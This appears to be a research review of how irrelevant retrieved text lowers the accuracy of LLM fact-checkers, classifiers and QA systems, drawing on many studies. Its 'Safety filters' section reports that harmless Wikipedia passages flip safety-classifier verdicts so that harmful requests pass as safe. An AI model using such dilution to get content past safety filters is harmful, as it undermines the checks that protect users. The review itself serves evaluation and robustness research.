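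All these tests used a single random document as filler, the Wikipedia article on llamas. A different text could have done more or less harm, and the study did not compare it with on-topic filler. Real search results also come as separate passages from several sources, whereas these tests put one block of evidence inside one continuous, unrelated text. The results show that irrelevant text can cancel the benefit of gold evidence, but the size of the loss in a working fact-checker could be quite different.

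### Ten random documents added to ten retrieved ones

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic prompt in *URAG*. Llama 3.1 8B had to mark each claim from DialFact, a set of statements made in conversations, as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The model received ten retrieved documents, either alone or with ten more drawn at random from the database.

With the simplest form of retrieval, the ten retrieved documents raised accuracy from 47% to 72%, and adding the ten random ones lowered it back to 47%.

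More elaborate retrieval methods were not much safer. Seven of the eight methods tested had raised accuracy well above the no-context baseline, and those seven lost between 12 and 29 percentage points. Self-RAG, in which a trained model decides whether to search and then grades its own draft answers, lost the most, falling from 68% to 39%. RAT, which revises a chain of reasoning as it retrieves more text, lost the least of the seven, falling from 64% to 52%. The eighth method, which relies on an older and weaker model, started at only 35% and fell to 34%.

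Several details of the set-up affect how to read these numbers:

- The clean condition was probably very clean. DialFact has only about 1.2 source documents per claim, so the ten retrieved items may have been mostly pieces of the right article. A typical web search would start from a worse position.
- The added documents made the prompt longer as well as noisier, and there was no run with neutral text of the same length.
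- One method, Fusion, cuts its documents off at 4,000 tokens, so the random documents may have pushed some of the evidence out of its prompt.
- The standard prompt tells the model to use only the provided context. If the no-document run used it too, the 47% baseline may understate what the model knows.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured uncertainty by counting how many of the three labels the system had to list to include the right one about 90% of the time. With the simplest retrieval method, adding the random documents increased the average from 2.05 labels to 2.36. With no documents it was 2.55. The model's verdicts were therefore no more accurate with the random documents than with no documents, but its probabilities were somewhat more concentrated. A program that used those probabilities to decide which claims to send to a human would have slightly less warning of errors.

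A smaller test replaced the whole DialFact database with documents about health, so the model had nothing relevant to read. Accuracy on 200 claims was 43% without documents and 34% with the simplest retrieval method, using a prompt that also showed the model how confident it had been on an earlier attempt. With so few claims, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The drop may also result from the instructions. A model told to rely only on its context could reasonably answer "not enough information" for every claim when that context is about health, and it would be marked wrong whenever the claim was supported or refuted.

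The same ten-plus-ten test gave very different results on two programming tasks. On short coding questions, where the model scored 88% without documents, adding the random documents lowered accuracy only from 86% to 85%. On matching a code change to its description, accuracy fell from 76% to 22%, about the same as the 21% without documents. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant text does less harm when the model can already answer correctly without documents. This fits both programming tasks but not ClimateFEVER, where accuracy fell far below the claim-only level even though the models could label many claims correctly on their own.

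### Lower-ranked paragraphs and swapped sentences

Random documents are an artificial addition, but a builder can easily add weak evidence by raising *k*. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, raised the number of paragraphs from 5 to 10 on 287 claims for which web pages disagreed. The model also received notes on the reliability of each source. They tried four prompts:

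| Prompt | Llama 3.1: accuracy with 5 paragraphs → 10 (%) | Qwen2: 5 → 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 72.8 → 71.8 | 78.4 → 79.1 |
| Reason step by step | 78.4 → 76.7 | 72.5 → 57.1 |
| Discount unreliable sources | 71.4 → 74.2 | 80.5 → 65.2 |
| Answer per paragraph, then combine | 75.6 → 74.6 | 67.9 → 50.5 |

Llama 3.1's accuracy hardly changed, while Qwen2's fell 15 to 17 points with three of the prompts and not at all with the fourth. Ge and colleagues attribute the drop to long inputs and distraction by less relevant paragraphs. But for the second and third prompts, Qwen2's macro-F1, a score that gives both labels equal weight, stayed at about 67 or 68 while its accuracy fell by 15 points. The model may have failed more often to give a usable yes or no, since choosing the wrong label more often would normally lower macro-F1 too. The accuracies are also modest for this dataset,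 where always answering "no" would be right for 236 of the 287 claims, or 82%.

In November 2026, Shah tested four kinds of damage to the evidence on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that replacing sentences with random ones did the least harm. On German claims, Llama scored 70.5% with intact evidence. At the milder of two settings, its accuracy fell to 66.8% when sentences were replaced with random ones, 49.5% when sentences were deleted at random, and 30.5% when details in the most relevant sentences were altered. Altering details lowered accuracy even more on English claims, from 80% to 22%, and to 17% at the stronger setting.

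Deleting sentences reduces accuracy much more than replacing them with random ones, which is surprising because both remove evidence. The scoring may explain the difference. Shah counts only "refuted" as correct, so accuracy largely reflects how often the model gives that answer. A model that finds gaps in the evidence may switch to "not enough evidence", which is scored as wrong, while a model that sees unrelated sentences may treat the mismatch as a reason to reject the claim. The small loss from random sentences could therefore mean either that the model ignored them or that they made it more likely to answer "refuted". Adding an equal number of true claims to the test would distinguish these explanations.

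## Do other classification tasks show the same loss?

Irrelevant documents also cause errors outside fact-checking. They lower accuracy on medical questions and change the verdicts of safety filters. Results are mixed in text categorisation, where well-chosen examples can raise scores by more than 20 points. All the tests below used language models from 2025 or earlier.

### How a similar text can mislead

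Text-categorization systems often retrieve labeled examples instead of evidence. From a collection of texts that people have labeled, a program finds those most like the new text and pastes them into the prompt with their labels. The examples show the model how people have applied the categories.

Similar texts can belong in different categories. Suppose a system sorts messages sent during a flood, and a new one reads, "No drinking water left at Northby school." The retriever might return the example "Free drinking water at Northby school until 6", which shares many words with the new message but offers help instead of asking for it. If the model copies that example's label, it files a request for help under relief efforts. The example acts much like a misleading document because its label is wrong for the new message. Such mismatches are common. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with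 Large Language Models* (2023), only 30.9% of the examples chosen by similarity had the correct label for the new text.

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) named this the copying effect. In one test on product reviews, the examples in the prompt included an exact copy of the new review with the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the wrong label 74% of the time, and GPT-NeoX 82%. Randomly labeled examples also do more harm when they are similar to the review. GPT-J scored 73% with no examples, 78% with 16 randomly labeled sentences chosen at random, and 62% when the 16 sentences were the closest matches to the review.

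Newer models also follow wrong labels. Across eight tasks in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with correctly labeled examples and 52.8% with inverted labels. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes similar behavior in a reasoning model on a sentiment task.

### Disaster messages

In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted tweets from 19 disasters into ten categories, such as urgent needs, casualties and relief efforts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B as released and after fine-tuning (further training on labeled tweets). With plain retrieval, the model received each test tweet along with the three most similar training tweets and their labels.

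| Retrieval method | Untrained model: accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned model: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.83 | 79.51 |
| Plain, with a standard retriever | 38.23 | 77.42 |
| Plain, with a retriever trained on the categories | 37.04 | 78.25 |
| Only when the model is unsure | 49.18 | 79.01 |
| Examples selected by comparing their labels with the model's first answer | 54.97 | 79.19 |

Plain retrieval lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 3.6 to 4.8 points and the fine-tuned model's by 1.3 to 2.1. The two selective methods raised the untrained model's accuracy but not the fine-tuned model's, which fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points. Those drops could be due to chance, even with 15,160 test tweets.

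The "unsure" method first asks the model to answer without retrieved examples, and retrieves them only if its confidence is low, which happened for 43% of tweets with the untrained model. Its results can differ from plain retrieval only on the other 57%. Accuracy was 49.18% with the "unsure" method and 37.04% with plain retrieval, so plain retrieval must have lowered accuracy on those confident tweets by about 21 points ((49.18 − 37.04) / 0.573 = 21.2). On the tweets where the model was unsure, retrieval raised accuracy by about 17 points. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives losses of about 1 and 2 points in the two groups.

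Han and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to retrieved tweets that concern the same type of disaster but belong in a different category. A retriever trained to group tweets by category reduced the loss for the fine-tuned model but not for the model that wasn't fine-tuned, which suggests that these tweets are not the whole explanation.

In the same study, a simple word-matching search raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.8% to 64.1%, so retrieval itself is unlikely to be the cause of the loss. That set-up supplied five or ten examples instead of three, and presented them as earlier exchanges in a conversation instead of as reference material. Because the search method, the number of examples and the format all changed together, the loss from plain retrieval may be due as much to the prompt as to mismatched labels.

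### Political texts and long lists of categories

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared prompts with no examples, the nearest examples or random examples. They tested these on sentences from party manifestos (49 categories), news articles about protests (5) and reports of political violence in Pakistan (12). Every prompt in the table included definitions of the categories. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and gives common categories more weight.

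| Texts | Model | No examples | Nearest examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | Mistral 7B | 40.4 | 55.1 | 39.6 |
| Manifestos | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Protests | Mistral 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Protests | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.2 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| Political violence | Mistral 7B | 54.8 | 77.4 | 63.5 |
| Political violence | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4 | 80.6 | 73.2 |

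Random examples did worse than the nearest ones in every row. They did clearly worse than no examples only on protests, where both models lost about 4 points. The length of the protest articles may explain this loss. A typical one has 444 words, so ten examples add more than 4,000 words to the prompt, whereas a typical manifesto sentence has 17 words and a typical violence report has 27. On political violence, even random examples helped, perhaps because they show how coders typically apply the labels.

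The nearest examples can also hurt performance on rare categories. They included the correct label for 94% of protest articles overall, but for only 12% of articles in the rare "demonstration" category. Adding the nearest examples lowered Llama's score on protests from 48.0 to 41.1 when all categories were weighted equally.

Accuracy was much lower when the retrieved examples had conflicting labels. Mistral was right on 83% of manifesto sentences when all the retrieved labels matched, but on only 48% of those where the top two labels were closest to tied. Ambiguous sentences would be harder to label anyway, so the conflicting labels may not be the cause. A simple vote among the examples would have been right on only 29% of these near-tied sentences, so the model wasn't just following the majority.

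To test copying directly, Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", throughout the examples. Among texts it had previously given either label, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the other label on 89% of the violence reports and 71% of the manifesto sentences when the prompt contained only the swapped examples. Adding the correct definitions reduced these figures to 79% and 9%, so written definitions can protect against bad examples, but not reliably. A systematic swap is a harsher test than one mislabeled neighbour among several good ones.

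When there are hundreds of categories, a system may retrieve a shortlist of labels instead of examples, and extra labels can distract the model. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, retrieved ten candidates from 351 product categories, but the correct one was missing for 14% of products. Adding categories that the model had often confused with those on the list reduced this to 1.9%. However, when the correct category was on the list, the model failed to choose it 21.9% of the time, up from 15.5%. The longer list still reduced errors overall.

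Clearer label names can help too. In *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification* (2024), a model rewrote the labels of retrieved examples before sorting users' messages by intent. Rewriting the labels raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

### Encyclopedia sentences for grammar and sentiment

In *Exploring Knowledge Filtering for Retrieval-Augmented Discriminative Tasks*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrieved Wikipedia sentences instead of labeled examples. Their model classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, questions by the type of answer they required, and texts as positive or negative. Wikipedia seldom contains information that determines these labels.

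With plain retrieval, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 82.2% across seven datasets. Removing sentences that the system predicted to be harmful raised the average to 83.9%, and making a separate prediction with each remaining sentence and combining the results raised it to 85.4%. To train the filter, Qiang and colleagues counted a sentence as harmful if it made the model less certain of its output by more than a set amount. Filtering alone added 2.7 points on grammar and 1.2 on question type, though the latter gain amounts to only six questions.

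These gains suggest that bad sentences lowered the model's scores by a few points, but not that plain retrieval was worse than no retrieval. Qiang and colleagues conclude that these tasks need external knowledge, but they mainly compare Llama with retrieval to different models without it. In an appendix, they report that a fine-tuned model averaged 86.3% on four of the datasets, where plain retrieval averaged 86.0%. If the appendix runs used no retrieved sentences, which Qiang and colleagues don't specify, plain retrieval made almost no difference.

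### Medical questions with fixed answers

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested how adding unrelated documents to good medical evidence affects models' answers. They used 100 research questions from PubMedQA, which a model must answer with yes, no or maybe. For each question, all four of their retrievers had found material that a language model judged sufficient for a correct answer. They gave five models this material alone, then with 20 unrelated documents mixed in.

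The table shows accuracy in percent. The third column gives the lowest and highest results across the four retrievers, and the last four columns give the results with the unrelated documents added.

| Model | No documents | Retrieved only | BM25 + 20 | Hybrid + 20 | MedCPT + 20 | TF-IDF + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 44–58 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 54–66 | 26 | 26 | 34 | 29 |
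| Mistral 7B | 46 | 39–53 | 31 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 36–40 | 31 | 26 | 29 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 35–38 | 25 | 24 | 28 | 23 |

In all 20 results, the model's accuracy was lower with unrelated documents than with no documents, by 7 to 17 points and 13 on average. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most from the evidence. With BM25, a standard word-matching retriever, the evidence raised its accuracy from 41% to 66%, but the unrelated documents lowered it to 26%. The evidence did not help the two Qwen models, but the unrelated documents still made them less accurate than they were with no documents.

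With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 20 comparisons also use the same questions, so they are not independent. The noisy prompts were also much longer, with 20 documents added to the standard five, so some of the loss may come from length alone.

Most of the noisy scores are also below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. The models may have shifted towards an answer that was seldom correct, such as "maybe", or failed to give a usable answer. Unusable answers are plausible because Llama 3.1 8B scored far below chance in another test in the same study. On multiple-choice medical exams, it scored 83% with one worked example in the prompt but 10% with ten.

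Ordinary retrieval, without added noise, reduced accuracy less. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested the five models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, using the top five documents from each of four collections. Average accuracy fell below the no-context baseline in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, lost 3.4 to 7.1 points from a baseline of 75.7%, while Qwen2.5 72B lost 0.7 to 1.6 points from 85.6%.

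Llama 3.1 70B lost 2.8 points with textbooks and 4.1 with a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies, and gained slightly with the other two collections. Nourbakhsh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two largest models as staying within 1 to 2 points of their baselines. Each test question has its own fixed set of options, so the task is partly question answering.

### Safety filters

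Retrieved documents can also change the verdicts of filters meant to judge other text in the prompt. She et al. tested three Llama Guard models, built to detect unsafe content, and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, given the same kind of instructions. Five harmless Wikipedia passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests, ranging from 3 to 24% across filters. For verdicts on chatbot replies, the average was 8.4% and the range was 5 to 15%.

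On harmful requests, an average of 72% of the changes turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". The share of harmful requests that the filters missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Most of the hand-labeled changes on replies were also for the worse, but the share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. These shares are based on only 30 labeled changes per filter.

One passage changed nearly as many verdicts as ten. On replies, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other filters' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. But extra passages made some filters' changes on harmful requests more one-sided. The share of Llama Guard 4's changes that were for the worse rose from 55% with one passage, when new errors and corrections nearly cancelled out, to 95% with ten.

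The pattern reverses for harmless requests. She and colleagues tested 1,569 that look risky, and the passages changed about 14% of the verdicts. Only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages seem to push the filters towards "safe", which corrects false alarms but also makes them miss harmful requests, so the net effect on accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. This explanation doesn't fit the replies, where 46.5% of 200 hand-labeled changes went from safe to unsafe.

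All the passages came from Wikipedia, so another collection could have a different effect. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs, especially for the steadiest filter, which changed only 3% of its verdicts on harmful requests.

### Prior knowledge and the need for documents

A harmless encyclopedia passage doesn't change whether a message is safe or a sentence is grammatical. For these tasks, retrieved facts add no evidence about the label, so any gain in accuracy must come from offsetting a bias the model already had. Developers can often avoid the loss of accuracy by giving the classifier only the text it has to judge.

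Leaving out the documents would hurt classification of political violence reports, because their labels follow conventions that a model may not know. The nearest examples added 22.6 points to Mistral's score. The PubMedQA questions also require outside evidence. Retrieval helped the Llama models on these questions, but unrelated documents erased the benefit.

In Han and colleagues' tests, plain retrieval lowered the untrained model's score more than the fine-tuned model's. On the medical exams, too, the weakest model's score fell the most. These results don't fit Han and colleagues' argument that retrieval helps weak models and interferes with strong ones, although the results of their selective methods do. Documents are less useful to a model that can already answer correctly, but these results give no reason to think that they also harm it more than a weaker model.

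## Which irrelevant documents do the most harm, and can random ones help?

On-topic distractors usually do more harm than random documents. A 2024 paper reported that random documents can raise accuracy, but the gain largely disappeared when other researchers repeated part of the experiment with better settings. All this evidence comes from question answering, where the model writes a short answer or, in one study, picks one from a list. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small.

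### The claim that random documents help

Cuconasu and colleagues tested language models on questions that people had typed into Google, using a corpus of 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages. Every prompt in their main experiment contained the gold passage and up to 18 others, which were either distractors (the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer) or random passages. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy when the gold passage came last, next to the question.

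| Passages added | Accuracy with distractors (%) | With random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one distractor, a passage that looks relevant but isn't, lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 13.6 points. The other three models, Falcon, MPT and Phi-2, lost 7.3, 3.6 and 2.1 points. Distractors from a different retriever, trained specifically to tell relevant passages from look-alikes, still lowered accuracy, and Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one of them in the prompt.

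The first random passage also lowered Llama 2's accuracy, by 7.8 points. But accuracy recovered as more were added, and with 14 random passages it was 2.2 points above the gold-only score. MPT gained up to 7.8 points, while Falcon lost accuracy at every number tested. The effect depended heavily on the position of the gold passage. When it came first, farthest from the question, 14 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy to 35.3%.

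The paper's headline gain of up to 35% comes from a second experiment, closer to a working system, in which the prompt contained the top four search results. These might not include the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, which is about 35% in relative terms but only 6.6 percentage points.

Random Reddit posts worked even better (27.9%), and so did strings of random words (26.3%). Random words carry no information about the question, so the gain must have come from a change in how the model handled the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. The model spread its attention more widely when random documents were added, tripling the entropy of these weights, and earlier research had linked very low entropy to garbled output. Cuconasu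 and colleagues describe this as a pattern and do not claim to have found the cause.

### Repeating the experiment with better settings

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first repeated the work under the original settings and got nearly the same numbers. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.8% with one distractor and rose to 58.7% with 14 random passages. They also reproduced the gain in the second experiment.

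They then looked at the settings. The original prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The program cut off every reply after 15 tokens. It also sent the prompt as raw text, without the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. The models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory.

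Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings step by step, always with the gold passage next to the question. At higher precision, MPT kept its gain from random passages, but adding 14 of them lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 60.9% to 53.6%. Mazuryk and colleagues still conclude that the effect persists at higher precision. In a later run with different software and apparently the same settings, adding 14 random passages hardly changed Llama 2's accuracy, which was 61.0% with them.

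The researchers then gave the original prompt to newer models. Adding 14 random passages lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for Falcon3, 3.5 for Mistral and 7.3 for Qwen2.5. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 67.9%, but the random passages looked helpful because the model produced placeholder text less often when the prompt contained more documents. In the gold-only condition, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those outputs were wrong. The model seems to have continued the instructions as if they were a form to fill in.

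Adding the chat template raised Llama 3's gold-only score to 67.5% and reversed the effect, since accuracy with 14 random passages fell to 35.2%. Many replies now opened with an introductory phrase and hit the 15-token limit before they reached the answer. These cut-off replies made up 46% of Llama 3's errors with gold evidence only and 73.6% with 14 random passages. (That figure is identical to the placeholder share, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

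With the limit raised to 100 tokens, Llama 3 scored 77.7% with gold evidence only and 80.8% with random passages added. Llama 2 still appeared to gain a lot, from 54.7% to 68.9%, partly because it kept using the option to refuse. In the gold-only condition, 51.7% of its wrong answers contained "NO-RES" even though the prompt contained the answer.

The last step was to rewrite the instruction in two ways, both without the five-token limit or "NO-RES". One version tells the model that it must extract the answer from one of the documents. The other asks for a short answer and tells the model to reply that it is unsure when it doesn't know.

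| Model | "Must extract": gold only (%) | With 14 random passages | "Short answer or unsure": gold only (%) | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral | 85.7 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| Falcon3 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

With the first version of the prompt, every model lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points when given 14 random passages. With the second, Llama 2 lost 5.0 points and Qwen2.5 gained 2.2, so a small part of the original effect remains in one model when the prompt again lets the model decline to answer.

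The better settings raised Llama 2's gold-only accuracy from 60.9% to 81.3%, a far larger gain than random passages ever produced in the same arrangement of documents under the original settings. The original baseline was low because the prompt and the token limit caused errors unrelated to the documents, and the random passages happened to prevent some of them.

In their reproduction, Mazuryk and colleagues retested only random passages under the better settings, and only with the gold passage nearest the question. They didn't rerun the experiment with four search results, which had used the same prompt and limit, so their work doesn't show how much of the 35% gain would remain. They also didn't retest distractors, so the size of Llama 2's fall from 56% to 43%, measured under the flawed set-up, is uncertain.

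### Scoring how distracting a passage is

*The Distracting Effect* provides better evidence on distractors, with newer models and a score for each passage. The score is the probability that a model tries to answer a question when its only document is an irrelevant passage and the right response is to decline. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − *P*(the model declines | *q*, *p*)

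The model is prompted to answer only from the document and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the document doesn't contain the answer. The program then reads the probability the model assigns to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". This test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

Suppose the question is "When did the Calder Street pool reopen?" and the probabilities of declining are as follows (the numbers are invented).

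| Irrelevant passage | Probability of declining | Distracting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Puffins return to the same burrow each spring. | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The Calder Street pool has six lanes and a tiled viewing gallery. | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Northby's Mill Lane pool reopened in June 2019 after a refit. | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The second and third passages are distractors, but only the third contains a date that could be mistaken for the answer. In the study, a passage counts as a weak distractor if it scores below 0.2 and a hard one if it scores above 0.8.

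To check whether the score predicts actual losses in accuracy, the researchers put one distractor next to the gold passage and averaged the results over both orders. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. With the gold passage alone, accuracy was 79 to 84%, about what Llama 2 reached under the reproduction's better settings, so a faulty baseline is unlikely to explain these losses.

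The published examples suggest that a passage does more harm when it offers a wrong answer than when it only shares the question's topic. When asked when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, Llama 3.2 3B had a passage with the correct answer, April 2005, but gave a date in September 2007 from a second passage about later episodes. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor. On average, the most distracting kind gave a wrong answer in hedged language, such as "may have been", and the least distracting kind discussed a related topic without answering the question.

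*The Distracting Effect* describes the score as mostly a property of the passage itself. *Beyond Relevance*, a short version of the same work by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, reports rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.76 between models, where 1 means that two models ranked the passages identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The models therefore tend to agree, but their scores for a given passage can still differ widely. One passage, which linked a Willie Nelson song to the wrong film, scored 1.00 with Qwen2.5 3B, 0.31 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B.

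The score also depends on how well a model follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B often answers even when the prompt tells it to decline, so almost every passage looks distracting. Builders should therefore compute the score with the model they plan to deploy.

Better search doesn't remove hard distractors. In *The Distracting Effect*, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. An irrelevant passage has to resemble a good answer to rank highly in both stages, and that resemblance can also mislead the model that reads it. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found at least one highly distracting passage among the top results for more than 60% of queries.

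### A retrieval metric that counts distraction

Standard measures of search quality don't reflect these differences. Precision counts every irrelevant document as equally useless, and so does nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives a retriever more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list.

In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage with four distractors. Accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower when the distractors were hard than when they were weak, although the two sets would score the same on standard retrieval measures.

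Their alternative, UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), gives each passage a utility *u*. Its size is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. The sign is positive if the passage is relevant and negative if it isn't, so an irrelevant passage's utility is minus its distracting effect. For *k* passages,

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities)/*k* + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/*k* )

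where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weight γ is 1/3 in the experiments, so distraction counts for a third as much as usefulness.

If one of five passages is relevant, precision is 20% whether the other four are hard or weak distractors, but UDCG differs. Suppose the relevant passage has a utility of 0.9. With four hard distractors, each with a utility of −0.9, the total is 0.9/5 − (1/3)(3.6/5) = −0.06 and UDCG is 0.485. With four weak distractors, each with a utility of −0.1, the total is 0.153 and UDCG is 0.538.

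To test the metric, Trappolini and colleagues built ten sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation with this order was 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for nDCG. That is an improvement of about 18%, half the average improvement of 36% that they report.

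Only part of the improvement comes from accounting for distraction. On the Natural Questions dataset, plain precision had an average correlation of 0.55. Grading the relevant passages by how readily the model used them raised it to 0.58, and subtracting the distracting effects raised it to 0.61.

The utilities can also guide the choice of passages. In another test, a program with access to each passage's true relevance picked the best five of 25 for each question. Choosing by utility instead of by simple relevance labels cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. Correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, so most of the avoided wrong answers became refusals.

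A live system can't do quite the same, because its passages aren't labeled by relevance in advance. The method also needs access to the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Trappolini and colleagues list fact verification among the tasks they haven't tested the metric on.

### Seven kinds of noise

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* also argued in 2024 that some noise helps. The table shows how six of its seven types of noise changed average accuracy across seven datasets when combined with gold evidence. It leaves out the seventh type, questions with a false premise.

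| Type | What it contains | Llama 3 8B: change (points) | Qwen2 7B: change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | False statements that support a wrong answer | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Orthographic | Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Supportive | On-topic text without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Datatype | Web links or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Semantic | Off-topic text | +2.2 | +0.1 |
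| Illegal sentence | Strings of random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |

The study calls the last three types beneficial, but their average gains are small and some individual results were losses. Off-topic text, for example, lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the StrategyQA dataset by 5 points. The study reports statistically significant gains for random words and for mixed data types, so chance may not explain them. However, a significance test can't show whether the noise helped the model reason or only corrected a problem with the prompt.

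Random words produced a larger average gain of 7.5 points across eight models on one dataset, but most of it came from one model. Llama 2 13B rose from 29.3% to 72.3%, while the other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points. The questions had four options, so 29.3% is barely better than guessing, even though the prompt contained the gold evidence and the other seven models scored 76 to 80%. Failing to give usable answers, as Llama 3 did when it output placeholders in the reproduction, would explain such a low score.

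The researchers argue that beneficial noise leads to clearer reasoning and more standard answer formats. They compared 100 pairs of outputs per dataset by hand. On average, the reasoning was clearer with noise in 37 pairs and without it in 31, and the format was better with noise in 26 and without it in 23. These differences are too small to give their explanation much support.

### What carries over to classifiers

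The distracting effect, defined as one minus the model's probability of declining to answer, doesn't work for a classifier that must answer TRUE or FALSE. Such a model can't decline, so every passage would score 1. A developer could add a "not enough information" label only for the measurement and subtract that label's probability from 1. This would identify passages that lead the model to give a verdict, though the model might behave differently without the extra label.

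A builder can also measure how far a passage shifts the label's probability. If a fact-checker gives FALSE a probability of 0.60 with no documents and 0.45 with the passage about the pool's lanes and gallery, the passage has lowered that probability by 0.15 and flipped the verdict. *The Distracting Effect* considers a similar before-and-after comparison but uses its own score instead, partly because that score requires no assumptions about what the model already knows. When a classifier must choose a label, though, the model's prior knowledge is part of what the builder needs to measure.

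A classifier that must always choose a label also loses one of the benefits of better passages. In the test by Trappolini and colleagues, avoiding hard distractors mainly turned wrong answers into refusals. A two-label classifier has to guess in those cases, and some of its guesses will be wrong.

The multiple-choice results in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* are the closest to classification. On-topic text without the answer lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 2.8 points, far less than a hard distractor did in free-form answering. A fixed list of options may protect somewhat against distractors, because a stray date in one can't become the answer unless it is on the list. But passages that supported a wrong option lowered accuracy by 41 and 52 points. For a true-or-false claim, the wrong label is always on the list, so a distractor can cause an error just by making that label seem more likely.

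Random documents caused only small losses in the reproduction, but unrelated documents did far more damage in the fact-checking test on DialFact and the medical test on PubMedQA. Position may explain part of the difference, since the reproduction always put the gold passage next to the question. A live system can't guarantee that position because it can't identify the gold passage. Adding random text to a classifier's prompt is therefore not worth the risk.

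Classifiers can also have the output problems that made random documents look helpful. For example, unusable replies may explain the below-chance PubMedQA scores. Before attributing a gain or loss to the documents, an experimenter should count unusable replies and abstentions separately in each condition, then rerun the test with a plainer instruction and a higher token limit.

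## How does the loss grow with the amount of irrelevant text, and why?

Accuracy falls at an uneven rate as irrelevant text builds up. In very long prompts, the first small share of distractors causes most of the loss, while in short prompts the first few may have very little effect. Researchers have measured this in question answering and artificial look-up tasks. Some related tests use multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, but none uses a fact-checker or a safety filter.

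### From five documents to a thousand

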